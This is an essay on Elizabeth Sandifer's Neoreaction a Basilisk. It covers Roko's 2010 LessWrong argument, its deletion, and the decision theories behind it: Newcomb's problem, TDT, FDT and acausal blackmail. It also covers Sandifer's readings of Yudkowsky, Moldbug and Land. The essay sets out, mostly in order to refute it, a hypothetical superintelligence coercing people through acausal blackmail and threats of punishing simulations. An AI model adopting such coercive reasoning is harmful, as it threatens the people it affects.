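# Elizabeth Sandifer on Roko's Basilisk and Timeless Decision Theory

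## The 2010 post, the ideas behind it and its deletion

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic and essayist, published the title essay of *Neoreaction a Basilisk* in 2016 and the full collection in 2017. The book is about neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement around Curtis Yarvin (who wrote as Mencius Moldbug) and Nick Land, and about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose readers formed the rationalist community. Its title comes from a July 2010 incident on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. A user called Roko argued in a post that a future AI might punish people who had failed to help create it, and Yudkowsky deleted the post. Sandifer took from the incident the image of a thought that harms whoever thinks it.

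Roko wrote for readers who already accepted much of the same theory. According to Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), his argument rests on at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong held. The one that needs the most explanation is a theory of choice, which is easiest to introduce with a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

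The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The contents of the boxes can't change after the player chooses.

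| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act that will cause the best results. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. The agent therefore takes both. But a good predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so CDT agents keep getting only $1,000.

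People who take both boxes do worse on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it predicts either choice correctly with probability *p*. People who take one box then average *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxers do better whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. At *p* = 0.99 the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. Defenders of CDT accept the arithmetic but reply that the predictor rewards people who are inclined to take one box, and that even they would gain $1,000 by taking both once the contents are fixed.

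Yudkowsky's alternative is timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation that it and any predictor of it both run. To forecast well, the predictor must have worked through the player's reasoning, or through something that reliably gives the same result, so the forecast and the choice are two runs of one computation. If that computation outputs "one box", the opaque box contains the million; if it outputs "both", the box is empty. A TDT agent therefore takes the opaque box alone and collects the million. On this account, the choice and the forecast match because the same computation produces both, and no influence travels back in time.

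The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong's wiki page about Roko's Basilisk, mutual cooperation pays $10 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player nothing. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of themselves. Defecting pays more whatever the copy does, so CDT agents both defect and get $1 each. A TDT agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice, and both get $10. Agents who are not copies can cooperate this way only if both run TDT and both know that they do.

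That is a demanding condition, and in 2010 the theory itself was unfinished. Yudkowsky's paper on it ran to about 120 pages and put off the formal statement of the algorithm, as the editors of RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* point out. (RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki, and its article is openly hostile to LessWrong.)

Rationalists use the term "acausal trade" for cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other but can predict each other's choices. In acausal blackmail, a threat replaces the offer, and it works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do.

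Roko also gave his AI a goal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky has said the proposal was already obsolete in 2004, the year he made it, but people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for a "Friendly" AI, one that preserves human values. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), LessWrong's parent organisation, existed to build such an AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

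### Roko's argument

Some of the pieces had already come together before Roko wrote. In March 2010 Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, posted about acausal blackmail as a consequence of TDT, drawing on what Yudkowsky had described at an SIAI workshop. Roko was then a prolific and respected poster, and, by RationalWiki's account, an intern at the institute. On 22 July he published a post about the guilt of altruists who give to the cause and neglect the people they love. The next day came "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the argument. It is dense, and part of it is in the comments. Laid out in order, with the origin of each step, it goes like this:

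1. People build a benevolent superintelligence whose goal is humanity's CEV. The goal is Yudkowsky's.
2. The AI has reason to want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die each day, and it could have saved many of them. More money for reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) would have brought it about earlier. Yudkowsky and the institute had long preached the urgency; Roko made it the AI's own motive.
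3. The AI is an "acausal decision-maker", in Roko's phrase, so it does not write off the past as beyond its reach. This is Yudkowsky's decision theory.
4. People alive in 2010 can foresee roughly how such an AI would act, and the AI can predict them in turn by simulating them. Two-way prediction of this kind is the basis of acausal trade, which LessWrong users already discussed. The fear of what happens to a simulation also leans on a view Yudkowsky held, that a faithful copy of a person is that person.
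5. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Expecting the punishment, people give more. This step is Roko's own application of acausal blackmail.
6. Those who have followed the reasoning are in the most danger, because they are best placed to model the AI, and the threat can only move people who model it. This is also Roko's.

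Roko granted that such a punishment "would be unjust", but thought it unjust in a way that was "oh-so-very utilitarian".

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which LessWrong's page reconstructs with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first. Bob is a program that will exist later, and Alice has read his source code. He could do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Bob runs causal decision theory, Alice can see from the code that he will not follow through, because her decision will already be made and punishing her would use resources without changing it. If he runs timeless decision theory, Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a copy of his code in her head, so his decision and her forecast of it match. Bob therefore seems to get the money by being a program that punishes.

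Whether he gets it depends on Alice, who might be the sort of agent that never gives in to threats, in which case threatening her gains him nothing. It also depends on her having the code. Nobody in 2010 had the source code of a superintelligence, and this difference between Alice and an ordinary LessWrong reader is by far the largest flaw in the argument.

Commentators disagree about what Roko wanted people to do. RationalWiki's editors introduce the argument as a futurist Pascal's wager that suggests people should accept certain ideas about AI, or pay for its development, for fear of punishment. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger replied that Roko meant the opposite, that nobody should build a CEV-based AI if it would torture people. The comment thread contains good evidence for Bensinger's reading. When a commenter objected that threats of torture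 would send a mob to the institute's gates, Roko answered, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed replacing CEV with a goal that could not use negative incentives on people who work against existential risk.

The post also offers donors a way to escape punishment, the "billionaire trick" of the title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality. A donor who buys one with a firm resolve to give the winnings to AI research has therefore paid in full in some branch. When asked whether he was doing this, Roko replied "sure". So he seems to have been both warning against the design and hedging against it. Neither is a fundraising appeal, and Bensinger found no case of anyone using the argument as one.

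### The comment, the deletion and the ban

According to LessWrong, the commenters mostly rejected the argument. Their main objection, which CDT-Bob illustrates, was that once the AI exists, torturing people over past decisions would only waste resources. RationalWiki's editors agree that the comments contained extensive refutations, and add that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk.

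Yudkowsky then left a comment, which LessWrong's page reproduces at length. He quoted Roko's remark that the idea had given someone nightmares, and said that he did not usually talk the way he was about to. He then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and continued in capitals. He argued that thinking in enough detail about a superintelligence that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the threat. He wrote that the right response to acausal blackmail was to ignore it, while accepting any acausal trade that benefits both sides, though nobody had yet proved this formally. He was banning the post so that it would not "give people horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them in such detail knew enough to be at risk, and added in brackets, "I'm not sure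 I know the sufficient detail".

In his comment, Yudkowsky accepted a general form of step 6, that such threats work through the victim's own thinking, and said Roko had invented "a genuinely dangerous thought". He also gave his answer to the danger, which was to ignore blackmail. Later writers often leave this answer out. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published in The Conversation, replaces it with an ellipsis that joins the insult directly to the line about the dangerous thought.

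According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He left a second comment in its place, saying that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this would be enough to justify the shutdown even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko deleted the rest of his posts and left. He returned briefly some months later to say that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the chance of serious harm to himself at something like 1 in 500.

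The ban lasted a little over five years. Moderators deleted comments from time to time, leaving rows of "comment deleted" on the site. Much of what they removed argued against the basilisk, which made refutations harder for worried readers to find. Yudkowsky did not give in when one user protested by threatening to raise existential risk very slightly every time a moderator censored a post, by sending right-wing bloggers emails that might provoke harmful regulation.

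Discussion grew outside LessWrong, and a few months after the deletion an anonymous editor added a passage about the forbidden idea to RationalWiki's article on the forum, telling readers that "they really do believe that". The passage later became its own article, and RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on what had happened, and scholars relied on it too. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), an anthropologist's study of the argument as a form of implicit religion, lists RationalWiki's address for the post in its references, with the note "deleted by LessWrong".

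The affair reached a much larger public in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote about it in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's premises, which made it forbidden knowledge for them. Bensinger objected that Auerbach never showed how many users, if any, believed the argument. But Auerbach was more accurate about Yudkowsky's motives than Auerbach's critics tend to acknowledge. He wrote that Yudkowsky suppressed the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, and that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk existed or ever would.

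Yudkowsky gave his own account on Reddit, and LessWrong's page reprints it. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who thought an idea would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. It had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV, but he worried that some unknown argument of the same kind might work. Since no such argument could benefit readers, he saw no reason to leave the post up. Elsewhere he called removing it "a huge mistake".

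This fits what he wrote in 2010 fairly well on the main point, since in the original comment he wrote about superintelligences in general and did not endorse Roko's idea of a vengeful but benevolent AI. The emphasis has changed, however. In 2010 he gave the nightmares as a reason in one comment and the psychological damage as a sufficient reason in the other, and both are less prominent in the later explanation. The later explanation also makes the danger sound more remote than it did in 2010, when he wrote half of one comment in capitals.

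By then, some of Yudkowsky's readers were openly criticizing how he had handled the post. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 LessWrong thread about a webcomic that had just joked about the basilisk, one commenter welcomed his Reddit explanation but thought he should have offered it years earlier, using the post as "a teaching moment". Another argued that a man who had censored the subject on his own site could hardly complain if people learned about it from RationalWiki. In a post from October 2015, when LessWrong lifted the ban and put up its own page on the subject, Bensinger wrote that a public scolding was the wrong way to handle the argument if someone might have repaired it. He thought that if nobody could, keeping up the ban was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards (information that can harm those who learn it or others).

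### How many readers were upset

The earliest evidence of harm is Roko's secondhand report, in the post itself, that one person at SIAI had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares", and wished to remain anonymous. The nightmares came before the post, so reading it cannot have caused them. Yudkowsky's statement about psychological damage to "at least some readers" is the only contemporary claim that the post itself hurt people, and he gave no number or names. Roko's later regret adds one identifiable person, though he regretted the whole body of ideas and not just this argument.

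RationalWiki's editors say they wrote a separate article on the basilisk because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea they could not discuss on the forum. Some of these readers were frightened even though they thought the argument silly. The editors do not say how many wrote. Their article mocks the forum throughout, which might be a reason to exaggerate the distress, but it also includes a long and fairly kind section of advice for such readers, which suggests that at least some people needed it. The LessWrong user Gwern reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously".

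The only figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered community, which asked whether respondents had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. The respondents were self-selected, and the question didn't separate mild anxiety from severe. The survey also came after six years in which the ban had made the idea famous. It is decent evidence that the worry extended well beyond one or two people, but it doesn't show how many suffered seriously, or how many did so in July 2010.

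Later accounts drew on this limited evidence and changed some of it. An Observer article repeated a rumour that a reader had had a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia's editors at one point changed this to several readers and attributed the claim to Yudkowsky. Similarly, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* presents the argument as a "belief" from Yudkowsky's website, without mentioning that he and most of the people who answered Roko there had rejected it. LessWrong's editors complain that writers who call the basilisk a serious concern among the forum's users cite only the moderation as evidence. They have a point, although they concede that the ban made better evidence hard to collect.

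## Sandifer's reading of timeless decision theory, and how it holds up

Sandifer brings up timeless decision theory late in her essay, during a discussion of race. She posted the passage on her site, Eruditorum Press, in May 2016, as the last of its excerpts from *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. She was still revising the essay then (the first commenter preferred this version to "the old draft of this bit"), so the wording in the book may differ.

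### The argument

Sandifer starts from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism from Martinique. Fanon wrote that a black man has two dimensions, one defined within the black community and the other by the part he must play for white people. Sandifer connects this with W. E. B. Du Bois's sense of "always looking at one's self through the eyes of others", and calls it dual consciousness. For both men it was a misery caused by real oppression. She says that a desirable kind is also possible, and that Yudkowsky is the best example so far. She finds TDT perverse but also wants something from it, so the passage is not only an attack on him.

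Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. TDT treats the Predictor's forecast and the player's choice as two runs of one computation. The player therefore stops asking "what am I going to do" and asks what that computation will output.
2. This turns free will into "a sort of self-prediction".
3. People who predict themselves look at themselves from outside while also deciding from within, and this is dual consciousness.
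4. To live by TDT all the time is to live in "a self-imposed panopticon", after the prison design in which an unseen guard might be watching any inmate. Such a person would wonder what the Predictor thinks of "their shoes, their job, their sexual tastes".
5. The imagined Predictor plays the part of a god. Sandifer thinks a believer's relation to a Miltonian God looks a lot like dual consciousness, and that Yudkowsky wants constant communion with the AI that will run him forever as a simulation.
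6. That, she writes, is why TDT leads to Roko's basilisk.

Sandifer also says that beings who can perfectly predict people are "inherently silly ideas", and that TDT's "only real virtue" is that it gives Newcomb's problem a single correct answer. She introduces TDT as the explanation of how acausal trade "gets established". These side claims hold up badly, though the dual consciousness holds up somewhat better.

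### Imperfect predictors

Yudkowsky's Predictor is less magical than Sandifer's. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) asks the reader to imagine having watched the Predictor get a thousand games right in a row, which doesn't rule out an occasional mistake. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the accuracy at 99%.

Much less would be enough, since people who take one box do better on average once the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times the sure amount. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold rises to 55% if the prize is only ten times the sure amount. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the same figure from a simulation in which the predictor read the agent's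 policy with varying accuracy.

Causal decision theorists object that such averages use the probability that the box is full *given* the choice, when a choice should be judged only by what it causes. They instead use the player's probability, before choosing, that the box is full. This probability is the same for both options, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it "a common misconception" that such problems need a perfect predictor. Their counterexample is an AI whose programmers can foresee with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Still, Sandifer has some respectable company. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who brought the puzzle into print in 1969, as saying that the predictor must be "almost certain to be correct", and Arif Ahmed as calling the situation "science-fictional".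 Neal himself thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, which nobody can do. (If somebody could, he adds, players would not know whether they were the person or the simulation, and even a causal decision theorist should take one box.)

How the predictor works also matters. The realistic predictors Neal describes sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict from how people in each category have chosen before. A student who knows this, and knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing about her own choice from the predictor's record. A TDT agent would have a further difficulty, because a predictor that goes by someone's degree is not running that person's reasoning. Yudkowsky's agent takes one box if there is a significant probability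 that the Predictor's computation gives results correlated with her own. TDT therefore doesn't need a perfect predictor, but it does need one that follows the agent's thinking to some extent, and not every predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate does.

### What TDT adds to evidential decision theory

TDT would be redundant if one-boxing were its only merit, because an older theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), also recommends one-boxing. Under EDT, an agent picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had done. She would be happiest to learn that she had taken one box, so she takes one.

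EDT and TDT differ on correlations that don't arise from anyone's reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds a gene that causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, 8% and 11% do. Gum therefore protects both groups. A simple EDT agent still avoids it, because chewing would be evidence that she has the gene. A TDT agent chews, as a CDT agent does.

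In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) explains how one rule can yield both answers. All three kinds of agent work from a diagram of what depends on what. An EDT agent keeps every correlation in it. A CDT agent cuts the links that lead into her own act, so that only the act's effects stay connected to it. A TDT agent adds a node for the output of her decision algorithm, draws arrows from it to everything that runs the same algorithm, and then cuts the links that lead into that node. This keeps the Predictor's forecast connected to her decision but disconnects the gene.

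Defenders of EDT answer the gum case with the "tickle defence", that an agent who notices her craving already has the evidence that chewing would have given her. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this works in a similar case about smoking, so they rely on another example, in which an honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. The predictor asks the owner by letter for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it is infested and she will refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying would show that the house is sound. But her payment has no effect on whether there are termites, and being someone who pays only makes her lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

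| Problem | EDT agent | CDT agent | TDT or FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both | takes one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Gum and the gene | avoids gum | chews | chews |
| Termite letter | pays | refuses | refuses |

So TDT has more to offer than Sandifer allowed. But it needs a general method for finding out what depends on an algorithm's output, and nobody has one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, the 2017 successor to TDT.

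### Acausal trade

Sandifer also conflates TDT with acausal trade. TDT is a rule for choosing, while acausal trade is something that agents might do with one another. Nothing is traded in Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor wants nothing from the player. Agents could also trade acausally without using TDT. The reading list on EA Forum's *Acausal trade* page includes work on "evidential cooperation in large worlds", in which people use EDT's reasoning and take their own cooperation as evidence that similar agents far away are cooperating too. The confusion is understandable, because LessWrong's readers met TDT and acausal trade together. TDT was also inspired by Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki Acausal Trade*, uses the same idea as background for explaining acausal trade.

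### Calculating and feeling watched

Sandifer's claim about the dual consciousness is better supported, at least as a description of how the theory is built. One advantage Yudkowsky lists for TDT is that an agent describes herself with the same diagram she would use for anyone else in her situation, so she does look at herself from outside.

Yudkowsky's agent chooses by comparing her possible outputs and returning the best one, not by predicting herself. She cannot know her decision until she has made it, because even a confident guess might change with further thought. A causal decision theorist, however, can get caught in self-prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow and has already written down, correctly, the city where he will be. If the man follows causal decision theory, he wants to flee to Aleppo when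 he expects to stay, but once he expects to flee, he wants to stay. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the $1,000 it would cost to flee.

The outside view doesn't imply an observer either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hypothetical worlds an agent considers to notes on scratch paper, "transient, useful, and possibly quite representationally thin". In most of life, a TDT agent has no predictor to consider. EDT, CDT and FDT agents all choose alike whenever everything correlated with an act is caused by the act, as is normally true of buying shoes. Even in Newcomb's problem, the Predictor responds only to the choice it expects, whatever the player's reasons. By contrast, Du Bois's observer looks on in "amused contempt and pity", and the God of most believers cares a great deal about reasons.

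Sandifer might answer that she meant people who "truly embrace" TDT as a way of life, and such a person could perhaps come to feel watched. One reader commented that her description of deciding while judging oneself from outside matched their experience of avoidant personality disorder, and that the idea of cultivating this on purpose was horrifying. The comment is evidence that the state of mind exists and is unpleasant, but the reader did not get it from decision theory. Sandifer also gives no evidence in the passage that communion with an AI god was "the whole reason" for Yudkowsky's work. The Alignment Forum's page on the basilisk gives a more mundane motive, his fear that people who did not understand decision theory would build AIs that behaved erratically.

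### From TDT to the basilisk

The last step of Sandifer's argument is the weakest. In Newcomb's problem, only the Predictor has to model anyone; the player needs to know only the Predictor's record. Roko's argument also requires the human to model the AI. Her panopticon leaves this out because all the watching in it goes one way.

She also applies TDT to the human, when Roko's argument needs it for the AI. Someone who believes that a future AI will punish people who don't donate has an ordinary causal reason to donate, since the donation comes before the punishment, so they don't need an unusual decision theory. Roko needed one to explain why the AI would carry out its threat when the donations were already in the past. The theory that grew out of TDT actually gives the human a reason to refuse.

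Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

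Once the letter has arrived, CDT and EDT agents both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent compares the results of her decision procedure outputting "pay" or "refuse" when she sees such a letter. If it outputs "pay", the agent gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer, who is a perfect predictor, never starts the program, and the agent loses nothing.

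The blackmailer can also make mistakes. Suppose that with probability *e* she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 1,000,000*e* dollars on average. At *e* = 0.09% this is $900, less than the $1,000 for paying, so the FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in her hand. The break-even point is 0.1%. (The paper has her paying at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. The figure looks like a slip for 0.11%, which gives $1,100.)

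So FDT agents do not refuse every threat. The break-even error rate is the price divided by the damage, so it shrinks as the threat gets worse. If the damage were $1 billion and the price still $1,000, the agent would refuse only if the blackmailer wrongly threatened fewer than one refuser in a million. Roko's AI threatens something worse than a large financial loss, so the calculation alone offers little comfort to a frightened reader, who also needs some reason to think that the AI would not punish people who refuse.

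The obvious reason is the one Roko's commenters gave, that punishing people for past decisions would be a waste. In a 2014 Reddit explanation, reprinted on the Alignment Forum's page, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle. But he admitted that the objection is decisive only under causal decision theory, and that theories like his own, which allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, also cast doubt on it.

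His second obstacle seems stronger. A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed the threat and complied, and it then punished no one. To rule this out, a person would have to know the AI well enough to see that it would follow through. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even deliberately. A LessWrong reader in 2010 could respond only to a rough idea of an AI, and that idea would have been the same whatever the real AI later did. The real AI therefore gains nothing by carrying out the threat against that reader.

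Even if people only need to foresee that the AI punishes, and not the rest of its program, a rough argument for punishing isn't enough, because the AI could consider that argument and then reject it. People can also easily imagine, in just as little detail, an AI that punishes them for giving in.

### Criticism of FDT and the unsolved part

Many academic philosophers doubt that FDT is a good theory of rational choice. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate decision theories. He considered a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An FDT agent who can see the million still leaves the $1,000 behind, because only people who would do that find the million there. Schwarz agreed that such people end up richer but denied that this makes their choice rational.

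In 2022 Schwarz added a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. People who would take only one box there now do worse, and he saw no way to tell which problem anyone is more likely to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside as unfair problems that punish an agent for what she would do in some other problem, though they conceded that they could not yet define fairness precisely.

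Another of Schwarz's objections, which *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes, is that an FDT agent asks what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. That supposition is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians often reason about unproved claims.

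The argument has recently revived. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that a decision theory is about which choices are wise, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. On this view, the person holding the blackmailer's letter should pay. One reader called this "tendentious", a way of winning by definition. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that the two sides are answering different questions, because a rational policy can include decisions that are irrational on their own. For threats, the question about policies seems more useful, because a careful blackmailer chooses her victims by how they would respond.

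Even so, nobody has shown that agents of this kind are safe from threats in general. The mechanical blackmailer is an easy case because she acts only when she expects to be paid. According to the Alignment Forum's page, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise at a loss can also bind itself to carry out a threat at a loss. According to the same page, no one has proved that TDT agents give in to blackmail, and no one has defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, although Yudkowsky called one "obvious" in 2010.

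A harder opponent is one who commits to a demand first and leaves the other side to take it or lose everything. In a discussion unrelated to the basilisk, Yudkowsky suggested a response to this, using a game in which two players split $10 and get nothing if they disagree. If one player insists on $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the first player would do better to propose an even split. Yudkowsky expects some version of this to work against every such commitment, but he has not said what the general version is.

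## The basilisk as the book's title and organizing image

### Where the word comes from

The basilisk of legend is a reptile that can kill with a single glance. The British writer David Langford brought the word into science fiction with "BLIT", a 1988 short story in the magazine Interzone. In it, a terrorist called Robbo stencils walls with an image known as the Parrot. The pattern exploits a flaw in the human mind, which crashes like a computer program given data it can't process. Robbo protects himself with goggles that break up his view. After the police arrest him, he sits in a cell remembering the fragments he saw. He can't stop his brain from putting them together, and he dies even though he never looked at the whole picture.

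Robbo's death resembles Roko's argument more than the legend does. Like Robbo, the readers Yudkowsky worried about would assemble the thing that harmed them, in their case by working out a blackmailing AI's reasoning in enough detail. On LessWrong, "basilisk" came to mean an idea of this kind. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), the name "Roko's Basilisk" caught on in the discussion after the post. Yudkowsky preferred "Babyfucker", a name meant to disgust people, and compared the idea to the Necronomicon, a book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that drives its readers insane.

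Langford later wrote a sequel in which chips in children's optic nerves black out every dangerous sight. Some of the children find that repeated short looks at a milder image make them resistant. Critics of LessWrong's ban similarly argued that open refutation would have protected readers better than deletion did.

### The essay and its method

Sandifer raised the money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk* on Kickstarter in May 2016. Her editor was David Gerard, who by her account is also the main author of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. Gerard had spent six months on the book, and reported that the campaign raised $3,000 in its first 18 hours. Higher totals funded more essays, starting at $4,000 with one on Gamergate, the 2014 online harassment campaign. Backers received the title essay that summer. The 2017 collection contains that essay and six others, on Gamergate, Donald Trump, the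 Austrian School of economics, believers in lizard people, feminists who oppose transgender rights, and the investor Peter Thiel.

The title essay starts from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked", as Sandifer put it in her launch post on Eruditorum Press. She treats the end of the world as given and asks what to think next. The essay has no formal chapters, but she counts seven "quasi-chapters", loosely separated by epigraphs.

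The book's three main characters are Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land. Moldbug's blog called for replacing democracy with states run like companies. Land, formerly a philosopher at the University of Warwick, turned Moldbug's posts into a doctrine in 2012 and called it "The Dark Enlightenment". According to Viewpoint Magazine, the blogger Arnold Kling was the first to call Moldbug "neo-reactionary", in the same week of July 2010 that Roko published his post, so both halves of Sandifer's title go back to that week.

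Sandifer adds John Milton, Frantz Fanon, Alan Turing, the novelist China Miéville and the television series *Hannibal* to this foundation, which she called "loosely stitched together" in her Kickstarter pitch. Much of the mood comes from the horror writer Thomas Ligotti's view that consciousness is a calamity for the beings who have it. In Eruditorum Press' *Comics Reviews (April 20th, 2016)* (2016), she also called Eugene Thacker, a philosopher who writes about horror, "a significant figure" in the book.

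Sandifer calls the method "recasting philosophy as horror". In Eruditorum Press' *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, a preview from near the middle of the essay, she describes it as a balance between two moments of assent. A thinker says "yes" to something frightening, then runs from it through a series of "nos" until another "yes" interrupts the series. She thinks the neoreactionaries do this badly because they jump straight to the most dramatic "no" within reach. As a way of reading, the method is better at showing where a line of thought becomes unbearable than at showing whether it is true.

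### Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land

Sandifer explained the title while answering a complaint that it smeared Yudkowsky. In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she wrote that the title "binds together two things", neoreaction and Roko's basilisk, and added, "Obviously I'm insinuating something." She referred readers to the book for most of the answer, but said that Yudkowsky was the odd man out among its three figures and that she had needed someone in it who "wasn't evil".

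In the third excerpt she posted on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that several of the essay's devices, including the horror reading, share a pattern of getting inside a person's thinking and turning that person's "own methods and systems" against them. The basilisk fits this description, although the passage doesn't mention it.

Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because Roko built his punishing AI out of Yudkowsky's own theories. Sandifer draws this connection herself in a passage quoted in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere* (Zoda, 2021), where ideas that LessWrong's users had "studiously internalized threatened to torture them for all eternity". But Roko made the argument, and Yudkowsky never accepted it.

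In Moldbug's case, the hidden threat is Marxism. He believes that universities, journalists and schools, which he calls the Cathedral, suppress the obviously better alternative to democracy. In her first excerpt on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer says that each of his arguments has a Marxist counterpart that leads to the dictatorship of the proletariat. She calls him a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, because he asks Marx's questions and begins with many of the same observations but then loses track of the argument. As part of her evidence, she counts 113 mentions of Marx and 469 of Hitler in more than a million words of Moldbug's writing. The essay in which he announces that "America is a communist country" doesn't mention Marx.

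The count is good evidence that Moldbug avoids Marx. An essay in the journal boundary 2 accepts the point and says that Moldbug cannot take Marxism seriously as a present-day opponent. The count is much weaker evidence that his premises lead to Marxism. To show that, Sandifer would have to trace one of his arguments there step by step.

Sandifer has a better example in the third excerpt, where Moldbug's own method does produce the thing he fears. He borrows Richard Dawkins's notion of memes, ideas that spread like genes, to argue that a parasitic set of ideas has taken over Dawkins's mind. To find a general defence against such parasites, he tries to work out what the most successful one would look like, "a formula for total world domination". Sandifer points out that he has ended up designing the Cathedral.

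In Land's case the idea is Gnon, the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" in reverse. Land defines it as "no less than reality, whatever else is believed". The name was useful because atheist and Christian reactionaries could both appeal to it. Sandifer connects the idea to Land's academic work, which was about the violent destruction of the self and ended in a mental breakdown. She suggests that he came out of this having found "an awful, inescapable realization about the way the world is".

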